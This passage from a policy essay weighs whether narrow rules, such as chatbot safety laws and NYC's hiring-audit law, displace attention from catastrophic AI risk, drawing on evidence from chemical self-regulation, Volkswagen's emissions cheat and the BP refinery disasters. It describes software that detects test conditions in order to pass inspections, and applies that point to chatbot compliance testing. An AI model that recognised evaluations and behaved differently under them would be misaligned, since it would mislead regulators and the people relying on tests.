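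In *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, a later paper covering more than 800 firms, Kalev and Dobbin again found that diversity taskforces worked and that "paper" policies often had adverse effects. They also found large benefits from mentoring and from recruitment drives led by managers. This is reassuring, though confirmation by a different team would be more so.

### What inspectors add

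Federal contractors are legally required to take affirmative action. In Kalev and colleagues' data, having a government contract did not by itself raise the share of managers from any of the three groups. The odds of being a manager rose about 8% for white women and for black men after a compliance review, in which federal officials check whether a contractor is meeting its duty. Only 32% of the contractors had ever been reviewed.

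Diversity training was also followed by better results among contractors. Among employers without a contract, the odds fell 9% for white women and 11% for black women after training. Among contractors, they rose 11% for white women and 9% for black men. Kalev and colleagues suspect that employers who may face an inspection put someone in charge of complying, so part of the difference may again be the effect of having a person responsible. Officials may also have chosen to review the workplaces with the worst records, which had the most room to improve.

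The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without inspectors. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt.

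Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, as King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The codes specified what kinds of programme companies should have but set no limits on pollution. One code required an "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could achieve by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

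King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry.

Dirtier firms were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. From 1990 on, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was modest, about a ninth of a standard deviation a year, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. But that test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about the 130 that were members at the start. King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but more confident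 that it did no good.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after Responsible Care began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. They suggest that the programme may have led the industry's critics to focus on the companies outside it. If so, membership reduced outside pressure on companies, roughly as the displacement argument would predict. But they did not measure that pressure. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the outset, or already made the easy improvements.

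Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used *instrumental variables*, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but should not affect pollution at a particular plant, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members, while plants in general were cutting theirs by 4% a year. The method fails if a company that runs its other plants badly also runs this one badly, which is plausible.

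The same two researchers found almost the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. The estimate fell to 0.66 when they instead matched members with similar non-members. Even the lower estimate implies that a scheme without inspectors or penalties made plants safer.

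One likely reason is that members had their own reasons to follow the safety codes, since an explosion wrecks a company's equipment and gets into the newspapers. Routine emissions cost a company much less. Whatever the reason, anyone who inferred from the members' progress on accidents that they were also reducing air pollution would have been wrong.

The association eventually brought in outside verifiers. A defender of the programme quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) pointed to a new security programme with third-party verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that all participants needed independent certification from 2005. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's warning concerns schemes that resemble the programme before 2002.

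### What a certificate is worth

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, encouraged outside audits from the start. To earn a certificate, a factory has to review its environmental practices, write a plan, decide who is responsible for what and have a way to correct problems. Setting this up and getting it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site, and auditors return every year. But the standard doesn't require the factory to pollute less or even to break fewer laws, so an auditor could certify a well-run management system at a plant that pollutes heavily.

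Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined whether certified factories obeyed the law more often. They studied 3,709 American facilities with significant air pollution, only 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. For each facility, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed it as breaking air pollution rules. They estimate that certification cut this share by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly four weeks a year.

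That estimate comes from a statistical model that first predicts which facilities will seek a certificate and then corrects for it. Potoski and Prakash report averages of 11.4% of the time for certified facilities and 12.5% for the others, a difference of only about one point. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the model's assumption about how badly the certified facilities would have behaved without a certificate.

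That assumption has some support. Facilities that had been in breach about half the time in 1995 and 1996 were more likely to get certified than those that had always or never complied, and so were facilities that inspectors visited often. But the model also assumes that a plant's emissions affect its legal record only by changing how likely it is to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that air pollution rules mostly specify equipment and paperwork, not quantities of emissions. This second assumption would be wrong if regulators looked harder for violations at dirtier plants, as they might well do.

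In a companion article, *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones did. But Nemati (2019) calls the findings on ISO 14001 and environmental performance largely inconclusive, listing four studies that found a strong benefit, three that found weak evidence of one and four that found none. Selection could explain some of the disagreement. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu point out that heavy polluters may seek certification to reduce public pressure and inspections, and may not improve at all.

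Potoski and Prakash think the outside audit explains why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care. This is a reasonable guess, shared by the regulators and plant managers they interviewed. But the two schemes also differ in cost, membership and purpose, the researchers measured different things, and no one assigned factories to audited and unaudited groups.

### Who keeps a promise to police itself

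Some regulators invite companies to inspect themselves. The Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowers penalties for companies that agree to check themselves systematically and report their own violations. Any company can make this promise, so the policy is useful for studying how symbolic commitments differ from real ones.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a history of poor compliance were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

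Toffel and Short's earlier working paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), found that facilities that committed to self-policing later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. When they split the sample, the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. Those with poor records, which most needed to change, showed no clear benefit.

This looks like a selection effect, since well-run factories probably make more sincere promises and would have kept improving anyway. A legislature that wants to make self-policing compulsory needs to know whether self-policing causes the improvement, because the law will also apply to badly run factories. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors can still treat a promise from a factory with a clean record as evidence that the factory is likely to comply, even if the promise itself achieved nothing.

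The EPA's inspectors seem to have read voluntary self-policing as evidence of good behaviour and relaxed their oversight as a result, which are two of the steps in the displacement argument. They gave self-policing facilities with clean records what Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday", but did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of those with bad records. This was sensible because the promise to self-police, the past record and the pollution all concerned the same factory and the same law, and the inspectors did not rely on the promise alone.

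However, if companies keep their promises because regulators are monitoring them, rewarding them with less monitoring may remove their reason to do so.

### Volkswagen and the limits of measurement

Responsible Care's codes were vague about results, so an obvious remedy is to set numerical targets and measure progress. Some evidence suggests that targets help even when companies miss them. Kalev and colleagues cite research by the economist Jonathan Leonard on 3,091 federal contractors with affirmative action plans. Almost none met their written goals, but those that set higher goals saw more change. However, employers that set higher goals may simply have cared more about reaching them.

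Emissions limits for cars avoid that problem because the government sets the number for everyone. For diesel cars like those Volkswagen sold in the United States from 2009, the limit on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, was 0.07 grams per mile. The official test ran the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds, so both the limit and the way of measuring it left very little room for interpretation.

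Volkswagen wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test. It monitored inputs including the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. When these matched the test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Nearly half a million of these cars were on American roads by September 2015, when the EPA formally accused the company.

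Researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagen diesels that had passed the laboratory emissions test and drove them on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

The theory of legal endogeneity concerns laws whose meaning is unclear, so it would not have predicted Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The company's engineers knew exactly what the rule meant, and so they knew what they had to fake. A precise rule removes honest disagreement about what counts as compliance, but it does not prevent deliberate cheating.

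The exact limit did help once someone had measured the cars on the road, because it left little to argue about. By contrast, a chemical company that met its waste-reduction duty by saving office paper had broken no rule, so nobody could have prosecuted it. An exact limit makes cheating easier to prove, even if it doesn't make cheating less likely. It is hard to say how common such cheating is, because researchers can study only the cases in which the cheat was caught.

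The Toxics Release Inventory has a related weakness, because companies supply the figures themselves. King and Lenox relied on it, as did Gamper-Rabindran and Finger. If members of Responsible Care reported more carefully than other companies did, some of their apparent failure on pollution would be due to other companies leaving more out of their reports. Explosions are much harder to leave out, which is one reason to trust the accident results a little more.

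The West Virginia testing worked because outsiders measured what the rule was supposed to limit, in conditions the software did not detect as a test. Similarly, California requires companion chatbots to give break reminders, and an inspector's test account is a fair check of this only if the company can't tell it from a real teenager's. It would be more reliable to ask some real teenagers, with their parents' permission, for a record of what the chatbot showed them.

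## What companies do to comply with narrow AI rules

Researchers have measured compliance with New York City's hiring-software law, Local Law 144, more closely than with any other narrow AI rule. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results online. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

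The auditor mainly calculates the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though anyone suing it for discrimination could use the ratio as evidence. The fine for skipping the audit is at most $1,500 per violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

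Employers also have a lot of discretion over whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after seeing her score, the employer can say that the score was one consideration among several, and nobody outside the company can check how much it mattered.

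In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required audits and notices of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit that the students could find.

Some of the other 95% may have been acting lawfully. An employer with no audit online may not use hiring software, or may use it but have decided that its recruiters' judgement counts for more. Others may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these employers apart. Missing notices are even weaker evidence of lawbreaking, because an employer can send them to candidates by post or email.

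Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer that gets a bad result also has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, and Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern. If so, the published audits would look reassuring even if the tools whose audits were not published were very biased.

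The New York State Comptroller's office looked for violations more directly when it audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Few complaints are to be expected, because applicants rarely know that software helped to reject them, and an employer that skips the notice keeps them from finding out.

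Some of the missing audits were probably violations, though nobody knows how many. The law's central measurement is very exact, but the law is weak because employers can decide they are exempt and hardly anyone checks.

### California's chatbot law, duty by duty

California's SB 243 gives companies less room to decide that they are exempt, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for systems such as customer service bots and some voice assistants. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that the definition could include general assistants and tutoring tools that nobody designed as companions.

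The duties themselves differ in how much they say about results:

| Duty under SB 243 | What the law asks for |
|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | A specific action |
| Remind known minors of this every three hours, and suggest a break | A specific action |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | A specific action |
| Keep sexually explicit images, and suggestions that they have sex, from known minors | An outcome, but only "reasonable measures" towards it |
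| Prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users at risk to crisis services | A protocol, with details published online |
| Report each year to the state on crisis referrals and protocols | A count and a description |

The sexual-content duty comes closest to requiring an outcome. The suicide duty mentions one, since the protocol must aim to prevent harmful content, but the company's legal permission to operate the chatbot depends on maintaining the protocol. A protocol that failed half the time might satisfy that condition, but a court could decide that it doesn't count. Injured users who sue can win their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

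None of the duties concerns how many users harm themselves, or even how many call the crisis line after seeing its number. This is defensible, because a chatbot popular with depressed teenagers will have more suicides among its users than a homework app, even if it saves some of their lives. Penalising the company for those deaths would encourage it to turn depressed teenagers away.

A legislature can still regulate what the chatbot does, and two later laws do more of this. Washington's HB 2225 requires companies to implement their protocol as well as maintain it, and to take reasonable measures against output that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. Oregon's SB 1546 requires a plan, based on clinical best practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot refers them to a crisis line.

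Oregon also regulates how companion chatbots behave towards children. According to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), when a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, its chatbot must not claim to be sentient, simulate romantic interest or pretend to depend on the user emotionally. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from giving rewards to keep the user talking, or from answering a goodbye with feigned loneliness, which an inspector could test by saying goodbye to it.

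These duties concern the product, and a company can't meet them by posting a document. But the Oregon and Washington laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how companies comply with them.

### The bills that resembled Oregon's

Early in 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska considered chatbot bills structured much like Oregon's. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identifies three differences, all of which could help companies.

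Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. Hawaii's superintendent of education supported that state's bill in testimony for a March hearing (Hayashi, 2026), but other witnesses wanted changes. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI accountability, argued that the exemption would cover Google's Gemini and Meta AI. On that reading, the rules would apply to a small companion app but not to chatbots from two of the largest companies in the industry.

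Oregon, California and Washington let injured users sue, but the most restrictive of the 2026 bills left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. The Hawaii draft capped penalties at $1,000 per violation and $1 million per operator. An attorney general's office with a small budget may never bring a case, and a large technology company could easily afford the penalties if it lost.

The remaining difference was the test for whether a user is a child. Oregon's "reason to believe" standard probably requires companies to act on clues, such as a user mentioning eighth-grade homework. Hawaii's draft required knowledge or "reasonable certainty", and Arizona's extra duties applied only to account holders who were minors. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a student-led campaign group, told the Hawaii committee that a company that never asked users' ages and ignored the clues could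 claim it was never certain. California's law, according to Gluck, requires actual knowledge, which is also a narrow test.

Companies and trade groups gave reasons for each of these choices. On lawsuits, a Nebraska technology association argued that leaving enforcement to the attorney general would avoid costly and unpredictable litigation that could drive start-ups away. Jaisimha replied that technology companies had been neutral on private lawsuits in California, Oregon and Washington. If that is accurate, the warning that start-ups could leave is less convincing.

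The industry's argument about age is stronger. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, says that companies can't verify a user's age without invading privacy, and it criticised even Hawaii's lenient test on those grounds. A strict test might lead companies to collect identity documents from every adult user, even for help with a spreadsheet. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, proposes that parents set a child flag once on a device and that apps be required to check it. It opposes a general duty to protect children from harm, and predicts that companies afraid of lawsuits would block too much, including useful information about eating disorders or suicide.

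Trade groups accepted some duties. In *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*, Bos (2026) wrote for the trade group NetChoice that AI disclosures, crisis protocols and safeguards on sexual content for minors were "thoughtful policy concepts". NetChoice objected to the bill's limits on using personal data for advertising and on profiling users to keep them engaged. TechNet, another industry group, also preferred transparency and safety protocols to rules on product design and data.

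These groups were therefore most comfortable with duties that a company can meet by adding a notice or writing a protocol, and least comfortable with those that could cost it revenue. Their objections may still be valid, since a ban on targeted advertising has no obvious connection to suicide prevention, and NetChoice argues that it would hurt small companies most. ITIF also opposes such a ban, but it considers warning labels and disclosures mostly ineffective.

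By contrast, consumer groups including the privacy organisation EPIC published a model bill in 2026 that treats chatbots as products and makes companies liable when their chatbots injure people, just as a manufacturer is liable for a faulty airbag. A company with an excellent protocol could still lose in court if its chatbot hurt someone. Companies would therefore have more reason to find out whether their safeguards worked, but they would also have an incentive to overblock, which worries ITIF.

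### Google's part in the drafting

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, according to Transformer, and its representative suggested changes to the text at the Hawaii hearing. A Chamber of Progress official said he had seen no model bill but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions. A campaigner quoted in the article said that technology lobbyists routinely supply the full text of bills. The similar wording across states suggests some coordination but doesn't prove that Google wrote the bills.

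In the transcript of a Nebraska Legislature hearing, *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee February 9, 2026* (2026), a senator holding a letter from TechNet asks the bill's sponsor, Eliot Bostar, whether the group brought him the bill. Bostar answers that his own interest came first and that he then worked with the industry to find suitable provisions. He says an amendment also came from work with industry and other stakeholders. Google's representative praises the bill for setting the same minimum standard for all companies and mentions that Google has long had a policy of referring users to suicide hotlines.

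Nobody testified against the bill at the hearing. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) records that the committee advanced it by eight votes to none.

The crisis-referral duty would therefore turn Google's existing practice into a legal requirement. This is closer to lobbying than to legal endogeneity, but the effect may be similar. A law that requires what a company already does won't change that company's behavior much. The duty could still change how a careless competitor behaves, which is the benefit Google claimed for it.

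Most of the six states now have a chatbot law:

- Nebraska's legislature folded its bill into a larger one, LB 525, which became law on 17 April 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act and the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) records.
- Colorado's governor signed HB 1263 on 29 May, according to Fox and Shah (2026), in *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*.
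- Hawaii's governor signed SB 3001 on 14 July, as he told the legislature in Green (2026), in *Gov. Msg. No. 1350*.
- Georgia and Idaho appear among the 11 states with chatbot laws that Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted in June. Arizona does not.

Legislators changed some of the bills before passing them. Murray's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* reports that some advocates of tight regulation thought Colorado's final version too weak, but it does require more than notices. The Colorado House Democrats say developers must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit conversations with minors and may not use rewards to keep them engaged. In Hawaii, campaigners had asked for rules on companion-style systems and manipulative design. The Hawaii State Legislature's final act, *S.B. No. 3001* (2026), has the stated purpose of protecting people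 from "manipulative, deceptive, or unsafe design practices" in such systems. Google's support for an early draft is therefore a poor guide to what a state finally enacted.

### How technology companies turn duties into documents

Privacy law has a longer record than chatbot law, and that record is discouraging. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman argues that Edelman's account of employment law also applies to how technology companies have handled privacy. Companies write policies, train staff and complete risk assessments, and these come to substitute for protecting people's data. A team required to assess a new feature's privacy risks can file the form and launch the feature unchanged.

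Waldman doesn't think the privacy staff are insincere. In his account, which *Minimum Viable Ethics* summarises, companies limit these employees' role in product decisions and prioritise features that make money. Their work can then serve the data collection they hoped to restrain. Laws that require procedures without specifying results make this easier.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* found a similar problem among people who work on AI ethics. The researchers interviewed 26 current and former staff at American technology companies, including engineers, product managers and researchers. These staff had made progress in turning one-off efforts into routine steps, such as standard documentation and reviews before a product's release. But they had little authority over the products and often failed to change them. They struggled to persuade product teams to act on speculative harms, and depended on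 support from senior managers.

It did help to be able to say that a regulator might object, or that the problem made the product worse. This is evidence for narrow rules, because a legal duty gives an employee who wants a safer product an argument for one. The drawback is that problems that fall outside the law and don't affect product quality are harder to raise. Alice, the fictional safety researcher, faces a more severe version of this, because her manager will let her work only on the fault that breaks an equity rule.

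Twenty-six interviews can't establish how common any of this is. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They found that staff had become more aware of the risks of AI, responsible AI work had become more professional, and companies used more guidelines and software tools. But many staff still lacked training and support, and the tools often didn't suit the products they were working on. Deng and colleagues want regulation to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance.

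The review is much better evidence about working life in these companies than about the safety of their products. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Staff may underestimate their influence if they feel nobody listens to them, or overestimate it if they are proud of their review process. The review also stops at August 2025, before SB 243 took effect, so it can't be used to judge how companies responded to the chatbot laws.

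### Products that did change

Some companies have gone well beyond writing protocols. According to ITIF, OpenAI introduced age prediction for ChatGPT in 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is used. Users classified as minors get a version with more content filters, and adults misclassified as minors can leave that version by taking a selfie for a face scan. Meta has barred teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves.

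Age prediction is hard to explain as symbolic compliance. A law that protects only users a company knows are minors gives the company a reason not to find out who they are, but OpenAI built a system to find out. It may have taken on duties it could have avoided. OpenAI may also have been preparing for stricter rules. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that the California Legislature has since passed a bill that would require companies to determine users' ages.

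Lawsuits probably influenced companies at least as much as statutes did, since companies facing bereaved parents in court had reasons to change their products regardless of what SB 243 required. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Google and the companion-chatbot company Character.AI settled suits in January 2026, and that Character.AI has banned minors from its chatbots. Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.AI. A witness who testified alongside Hayashi in Hawaii noted that OpenAI introduced parental controls after a family claimed that ChatGPT had coached their son in methods of self-harm.

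These influences are hard to separate because the suicides that led to the lawsuits also led to the laws. We also can't tell from the product changes how many children are safer, because a teenager can borrow an adult's account, and someone who loses access to one chatbot may move to a worse one. But a company that turns away its younger users has made a substantive change and given up business to do so.

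### What the rules measure and what the models can do

The first premise of the displacement argument is that compliance with narrow rules is largely symbolic, or that it leaves dangerous capabilities untouched even when it is real. The evidence that compliance is largely symbolic is mixed. Local Law 144 has produced few visible audits and little enforcement. SB 243 relies heavily on a protocol, but chatbot companies have made substantial changes to their products, possibly for several reasons.

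An auditor under Local Law 144 compares how often software selects men and women. California's suicide prevention office will receive counts of crisis referrals, and an inspector in Oregon might check how a companion chatbot responds when a child says goodbye. All of these results could stay the same while the underlying model became far better at hacking, as Moonshot's did between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

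Some of the rules deliberately avoid regulating the underlying model. A supporter of Nebraska's bill praised it for not making developers of foundational models automatically liable for how other companies used their models. This makes sense for a chatbot law, since the company that turns a model into a companion for teenagers is usually best placed to make it safe for them. But such a law can work as intended without anyone examining what the model can do.

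The second half of the premise therefore holds, at least for cyberattacks, but this is a modest finding because nobody designed break reminders to limit hacking. The rules would deserve criticism on this point only if someone had offered them as protection against cyberattacks.

Models became better at hacking at the same time as narrow rules took effect, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the rules caused the improvement. Developers had strong reasons to improve their models anyway, because customers pay for programming ability and hacking ability tends to come with it. Moonshot even tried to hold its latest model back, and it is hard to see how SB 243, California's chatbot law, could have caused the improvement that remained. California's catastrophic-risk law, SB 53, took effect on the same day, so anyone who blames SB 243 for changes in AI models in 2026 would have to explain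 why SB 53 is not equally to blame.

Better evidence of harm would be a case where a developer moved staff from testing dangerous capabilities to chatbot compliance and, as a result, missed a problem or released a model too early. The interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics* make this conceivable, but they are about ethics staff and include no such case.

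## When a good record on common harms is taken as proof of safety from disasters

The second premise of the displacement argument is that legislators, regulators or the public take compliance with narrow rules as evidence that a developer is safe in general. Most narrow AI rules are too new to provide a good test of this. Oil refining and banking have longer records, and in both industries the same managers and regulators were responsible for preventing common, smaller harms as well as rare disasters.

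### Injuries and explosions at Texas City

*Personal safety* at a refinery means preventing falls, strains, vehicle crashes and other accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. *Process safety* means preventing leaks, fires and explosions that can start in the refining process and kill many people at once, including people who live nearby. Gloves, guard rails and training improve personal safety, but process safety depends more on sound pipes, working alarms and working out in advance what happens if a tank overfills.

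On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. Shortly before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed. Liquid shot out of an old vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around nearby temporary trailers and injured another 180 people.

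The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). The CSB concluded that one underlying cause of the accident was that BP measured safety badly. The refinery's very low rate of personal injuries gave the company a misleading picture of its process safety.

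BP had used this measure in its pay and reporting. In the 2003–04 bonus plan, cost counted for 50% and safety for 10%, and the only safety measure was the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the site had its "best ever" injury rate. Four months earlier, a ruptured furnace pipe had started a fire that did $30 million of damage. Three workers died in accidents at the site that year, but bonuses there still went up.

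CSB also found direct evidence of the inference in the second premise. A BP vice-president responsible for safety in refining said that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. Meanwhile, leaks and other escapes of material at the refinery had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this figure but did not use it to manage the site.

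On the CSB's recommendation, BP also set up an outside panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to assess safety culture and oversight at its five American refineries. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for acceptable process safety at all five, and that BP was not the only company to use injury rates this way. The panel was not asked to find the cause of the Texas City explosion, so its findings are better evidence of a general habit of relying on injury rates than of what led to the 15 deaths.

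Executives also had financial reasons not to act on the dangers at Texas City. The refinery's capital spending fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and in late 2004 BP's refining leaders asked for another 25% budget cut. Someone who wants to spend less on equipment will welcome a falling injury rate. CSB treats cost-cutting as a separate cause of the disaster, and it's hard to know whether the executives would have acted if the injury rate had been worse.

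BP had people who understood the difference. After three serious incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, three BP engineers, including the manager in charge of process safety at Texas City, published an article on the lessons for the industry. They warned that traditional measures, such as days away from work, were poor indicators of process safety. Consultants who surveyed the Texas City workforce in late 2004 found that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe.

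So the injury rate misled executives who saw the refinery mostly through summary figures, but it didn't mislead the people closest to the equipment. Legislators and the public usually know even less about a company than its executives do.

### The inspectors who followed the injury rate

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made a similar mistake. It had enforced a rule on process safety since 1992, but nationally it concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. CSB concluded that this had reduced OSHA's attention to rarer, catastrophic accidents. CBS News reported that OSHA had made only one process safety inspection at the Texas City refinery, in 1998, apart from narrower visits after accidents and complaints.

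After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations at the refinery and fined BP $21 million, then the largest fine OSHA had ever issued. Some of these violations probably already existed in 2004. However, CSB found that few OSHA inspectors had the training for a full process safety inspection, so the agency might have missed them even if it had ignored injury rates.

This is the best evidence for the second premise in either industry, because a regulator used figures on common harms to decide where to look for dangers of a different kind. The displacement was in enforcement. The rule on catastrophic accidents was not weakened, but inspectors seldom checked whether refineries with few injuries were following it.

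### How much an injury rate can reveal

A short calculation shows why the inference is weak. Its figures are invented, except for BP's leak counts. Suppose half of all refineries are well run and have a 1% chance of a major explosion each year, while the other half are badly run and have a 5% chance. An inspector who knows nothing else about a refinery should estimate its annual risk at 3%.

The inspector then learns that the refinery has a low injury rate. If injuries come from wet floors and missing gloves, and explosions have unrelated causes, low injury rates will be just as common at badly run refineries as at well-run ones. The inspector has then learned nothing about explosions, so the estimate should stay at 3%.

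In reality, good management probably helps to prevent both. The Baker Panel believed that most accidents of either type ultimately come from flaws in the systems meant to prevent them. So suppose that 60% of well-run refineries have low injury rates, compared with 40% of badly run ones. A refinery with a low rate then has a 60% chance of being well run, and its yearly risk of an explosion is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%.

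That is lower than 3%, but not by enough to justify cancelling an inspection. The estimate would fall to 1.5% only if low injury rates were seven times as common at well-run refineries as at badly run ones. The Baker Panel found that injury rates had not predicted process safety at BP's five refineries. This suggests a much weaker connection, although five refineries are too few to measure it.

A long period without an explosion is not much more informative. In this example, a badly run refinery has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one, and a well-run refinery about 90%. Ten years without an explosion therefore also lower the estimate to about 2.6%.

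Leaks are a better guide, because explosions often start with a leak. If one leak in 20,000 led to a major explosion, the 399 leaks at Texas City in 2002 would imply a yearly risk of about 2%, and the 607 leaks in 2004 about 3%. Most leaks are trivial, but a large refinery has enough of them for a trend to show up within a year or two.

### Seven years without a lost-time injury

On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. They came partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. That evening, oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history.

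The crew and BP's supervisors on the rig had misread a pressure test earlier that day and decided that the well was sealed. The injury record doesn't explain that mistake. Deepwater Horizon shows that a good injury record can exist alongside a serious danger, but it is weaker evidence than Texas City that anyone relied on the record when deciding what to check.

In a 2011 filing to shareholders, Transocean described 2010 as its best year ever for safety, although 11 people had died on one of its rigs that year. The company had followed its own formula, which was based on the rate of incidents and their potential severity, and it awarded its executives bonuses partly because of the result. After a public outcry, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

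The oil industry developed better measures of process safety. The Baker Panel had urged BP to help create common indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for recording leaks and other process failures. By April 2025 the CSB was satisfied with the responses to 25 of its 26 recommendations on Texas City, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

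### A bank regulator with other things on its mind

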